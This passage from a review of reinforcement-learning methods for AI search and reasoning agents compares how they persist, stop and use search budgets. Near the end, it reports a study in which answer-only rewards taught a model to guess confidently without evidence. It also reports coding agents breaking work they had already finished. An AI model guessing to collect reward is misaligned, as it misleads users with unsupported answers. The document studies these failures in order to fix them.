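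Comparing Persistent Exploration with Never Give Up, which makes extra attempts from scratch, tests whether keeping the failed search helps. When a group of attempts has no right answers, Never Give Up makes eight new attempts half the time. Persistent Exploration scored 6.6 percentage points higher on hard questions, but the percentages imply a test of 106 questions, so the lead is only seven questions. The two methods were about equal on medium questions. Persistent Exploration also continued every failed attempt, so it may have had more extra practice than Never Give Up. Keeping the failed search seems to help, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

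The extra parts of the loss mattered less on hard questions. The model got one fewer hard question right without the penalty on deleted answers, and two fewer without the accept-or-retry training. Most of the gain on hard questions probably comes from continuing the failed attempts during training.

The trained model also searched too much. Sarch and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the behavior in about 500 runs.

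| Behavior | Standard training | Persistent Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped although the evidence was ambiguous | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| Stopped on supporting evidence | 72.5% | 35.9% |
| Returned to a region without learning anything new | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| Repeated an action that had failed | 1.6% | 45.2% |

Premature stopping fell by more than half, but so did justified stopping, even though the reward penalized extra zooms and repeated crops. Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs to become more selective about when it persists.

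### Rewarding confidence that grows gradually

A model can also commit too early within a chain of thought. Gai and colleagues trained against this with a method they call progressive confidence shaping. At six points in each chain, from 0% to 100% of its length, they sample ten short answers and record the share that are correct. They multiply the six shares by fixed weights,

w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5),

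add up the results and subtract the total from the attempt's advantage. Suppose the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The total is −0.80, so the attempt gets a bonus of 0.80. If the model has the right answer at all six points, the total is zero and it gets no bonus. If it starts with the right answer and then loses it, the total is positive and the attempt gets a penalty.

The method therefore discourages early commitment mostly by giving it no bonus. It can't detect early commitment to a wrong answer, because a chain that never reaches the right answer scores zero at every point. It does help with the all-wrong groups, because a failed attempt that reaches the right answer late in its reasoning and then drops it may still earn a small bonus.

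Accuracy on the hard version of the Countdown number puzzle rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, while on an easier version it rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. Shaping the reward for only the correct attempts raised accuracy on the hard version by 24 points, but this doesn't prove that discouraging early commitment was the cause. The shaping also gives correct, gradual attempts a larger total reward, which could speed up learning by itself. Giving every correct attempt a flat bonus of the same average size would separate the two effects.

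The gains outside this puzzle were smaller. On AIME 2025, a 1.5B model solved 13 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11. A user who asks only once may not see this difference. On a separate set of hard math problems, a 7B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. The method needs 60 extra short answers for every training attempt, but none after training.

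### Teaching a model to use its budget

Telling an agent its budget isn't enough to make it stop at the right time. Zhang and colleagues found that giving agents more information about their budgets changed when they stopped but didn't make them base the decision on the evidence. Sun and colleagues trained AnySearch, the agent that answered the Philipsburg question correctly, to fit its search to the budget.

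Training has two phases. For the first 100 steps, the budget falls from five searches to one, and before each turn the prompt shows how many searches remain. The agent also has to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. For the next 400 steps, the agent gets only the total budget at the start, as it will in use. Training then concentrates on the budgets where the agent's accuracy is lowest, which are mostly the small ones.

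A correct answer also earns a bonus for saving searches, which is the product of two numbers:

share of budget saved = (B − u) / B

efficiency within the group = 1 − (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

Here B is the budget, u is the number of searches used, and u_min and u_max are the fewest and most searches used by any correct attempt in the group. Suppose three of five attempts are right and use two, three and four searches, with a budget of five. Their scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Multiplying these by 0.3 and by the share of attempts that were right, 0.6, gives bonuses of about 0.11, 0.04 and 0. A correct answer by itself earns 0.5.

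A wrong answer gets no bonus, however quickly the agent reaches it, and the bonus shrinks on questions the agent usually gets wrong. The bonus therefore gives the agent little incentive to search less on hard questions.

With a budget of five searches, AnySearch averaged 43.1% on seven benchmarks using Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 40.3% for the best other trained agent. On Bamboogle, one of the seven, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a budget not used in training. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a separate study from Apple, also found that one trained model could adapt to budgets not used in training. Agents given the budget only in their prompt often exceeded it.

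Sun and colleagues checked whether the bonus for saving searches causes early stopping. They compared AnySearch with a version trained without the bonus on about 12,600 questions. AnySearch was wrong and the other version right on 77 questions, and AnySearch had searches left on 41 of those, or 0.33% of the test. The reverse was true on 417 questions, where AnySearch was right and the other version wrong.

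The bonus clearly helped more than it hurt, but the 0.33% figure doesn't measure the rate of early stopping. Both versions were wrong on roughly 7,800 questions, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those AnySearch could have answered with its remaining searches. Resuming the search on a sample of those questions would give a better estimate of early stopping.

In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) instead give a limited bonus for using tools, again only when the answer earns some reward. Training raised their 9B model's score on long web searches by up to 8.7 points. They also gave the model more context and removed old search results, so the bonus may not explain the gain. A bonus for searching less suits questions that need two or three searches, but rewarding tool use may suit those that need dozens.

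### KARL's searches before and after training

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes a search agent that became more accurate and quicker to stop. The researchers trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, in two rounds of reinforcement learning on questions that require searching a large document collection. They then compared the original model and the versions from each round on 87 questions for which all three had found every needed document.

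| Version | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91 | 53% |
| After one round | 52 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 32 | 71% |

In all three versions, most searches came after the agent already had the listed documents, so the reduction was largely in over-search. Even after two rounds, runs that ended in a wrong answer averaged 56.5 searches after the agent had every listed document, so more searching couldn't supply missing evidence.

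One question asked for the publisher of a graphic novel. The original model identified the right publisher by its fourth search but couldn't confirm one of the five clues, that the author shares a name with a *Star Wars* character. It kept searching until it reached its 200-step limit and never answered. KARL answered correctly without confirming that clue, after 57 steps in one run and seven in another. A stopping gate that required evidence for every clue would have rejected both answers.

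Training didn't eliminate over-search. On a question about a maid in a novel, KARL found her name with its seventh search, then made 12 more. Some were useful checks that found the exact book review the question referred to, but others repeatedly looked up the author's family.

KARL could also persist when necessary. It answered one question at step 155, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on it at step 25.

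On another question, though, KARL stopped too early. It had to identify a cricket match from nine clues about the scores, and its searches returned the right scorecard. It kept looking for a page that stated the totals instead of adding up the runs to check the clues. After 13 searches it decided that the match might be fictional and gave no answer. It had plenty of budget left, but an instruction to search again might not have helped, because it needed to do arithmetic on a page it already had.

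KARL gave up early more often after training. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to associate short runs with right answers. Easy questions produce short runs that usually end in right answers, so an agent could learn to stop early without learning which questions are easy.

### How training can go wrong

Training for longer runs can make a model break work it has already finished. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares coding agents trained on runs of different lengths. On one task, a version trained with an 8K limit succeeded in five of eight attempts and took about 13 turns, while a version trained with a 16K limit succeeded in three and took about 23 turns. On another task, the 16K version often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script trying to fix it. However, the 16K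 version was better at recovering from errors on tasks that required it, so the best training length depends on the task.

A reward that counts only right answers can also teach a model to guess. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, it earns 0.05 on average, while answering "not found" earns nothing. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them. After 100 steps of the training used for Search-R1, it declined only 3% to 14%, so a user would see more confident answers without evidence.

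Even a small change to the reward can affect how often agents finish with a readable answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), agents failed to give one within their turn limit in 22.8% of runs when only an exact match earned a reward. They failed in 5.0% of runs when the reward also gave credit for partly correct answers and proper formatting.

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the gains may not carry over to larger models or different tasks. Persistent Exploration scored 66.0% on VisualProbe's hard questions and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60.4% when both had the zoom tool. But on a benchmark that requires combining details from maps and charts, Persistent Exploration scored 53.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 84.9%.

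Changing the tool also made a bigger difference than training did. Sonnet 5 scored only 29.2% on the same hard questions with its own image tools, and the researchers' zoom tool raised that by about 31 points without any training. A developer should therefore try better tools first, especially with a commercial model whose weights aren't available.

A developer who does train a model should test it on easy questions, hard questions and questions that the available sources can't answer. A developer who tested only on hard questions would have missed the trained model's wasted searches, and one who left out unanswerable questions would have missed the guessing in *EchoSpec*.
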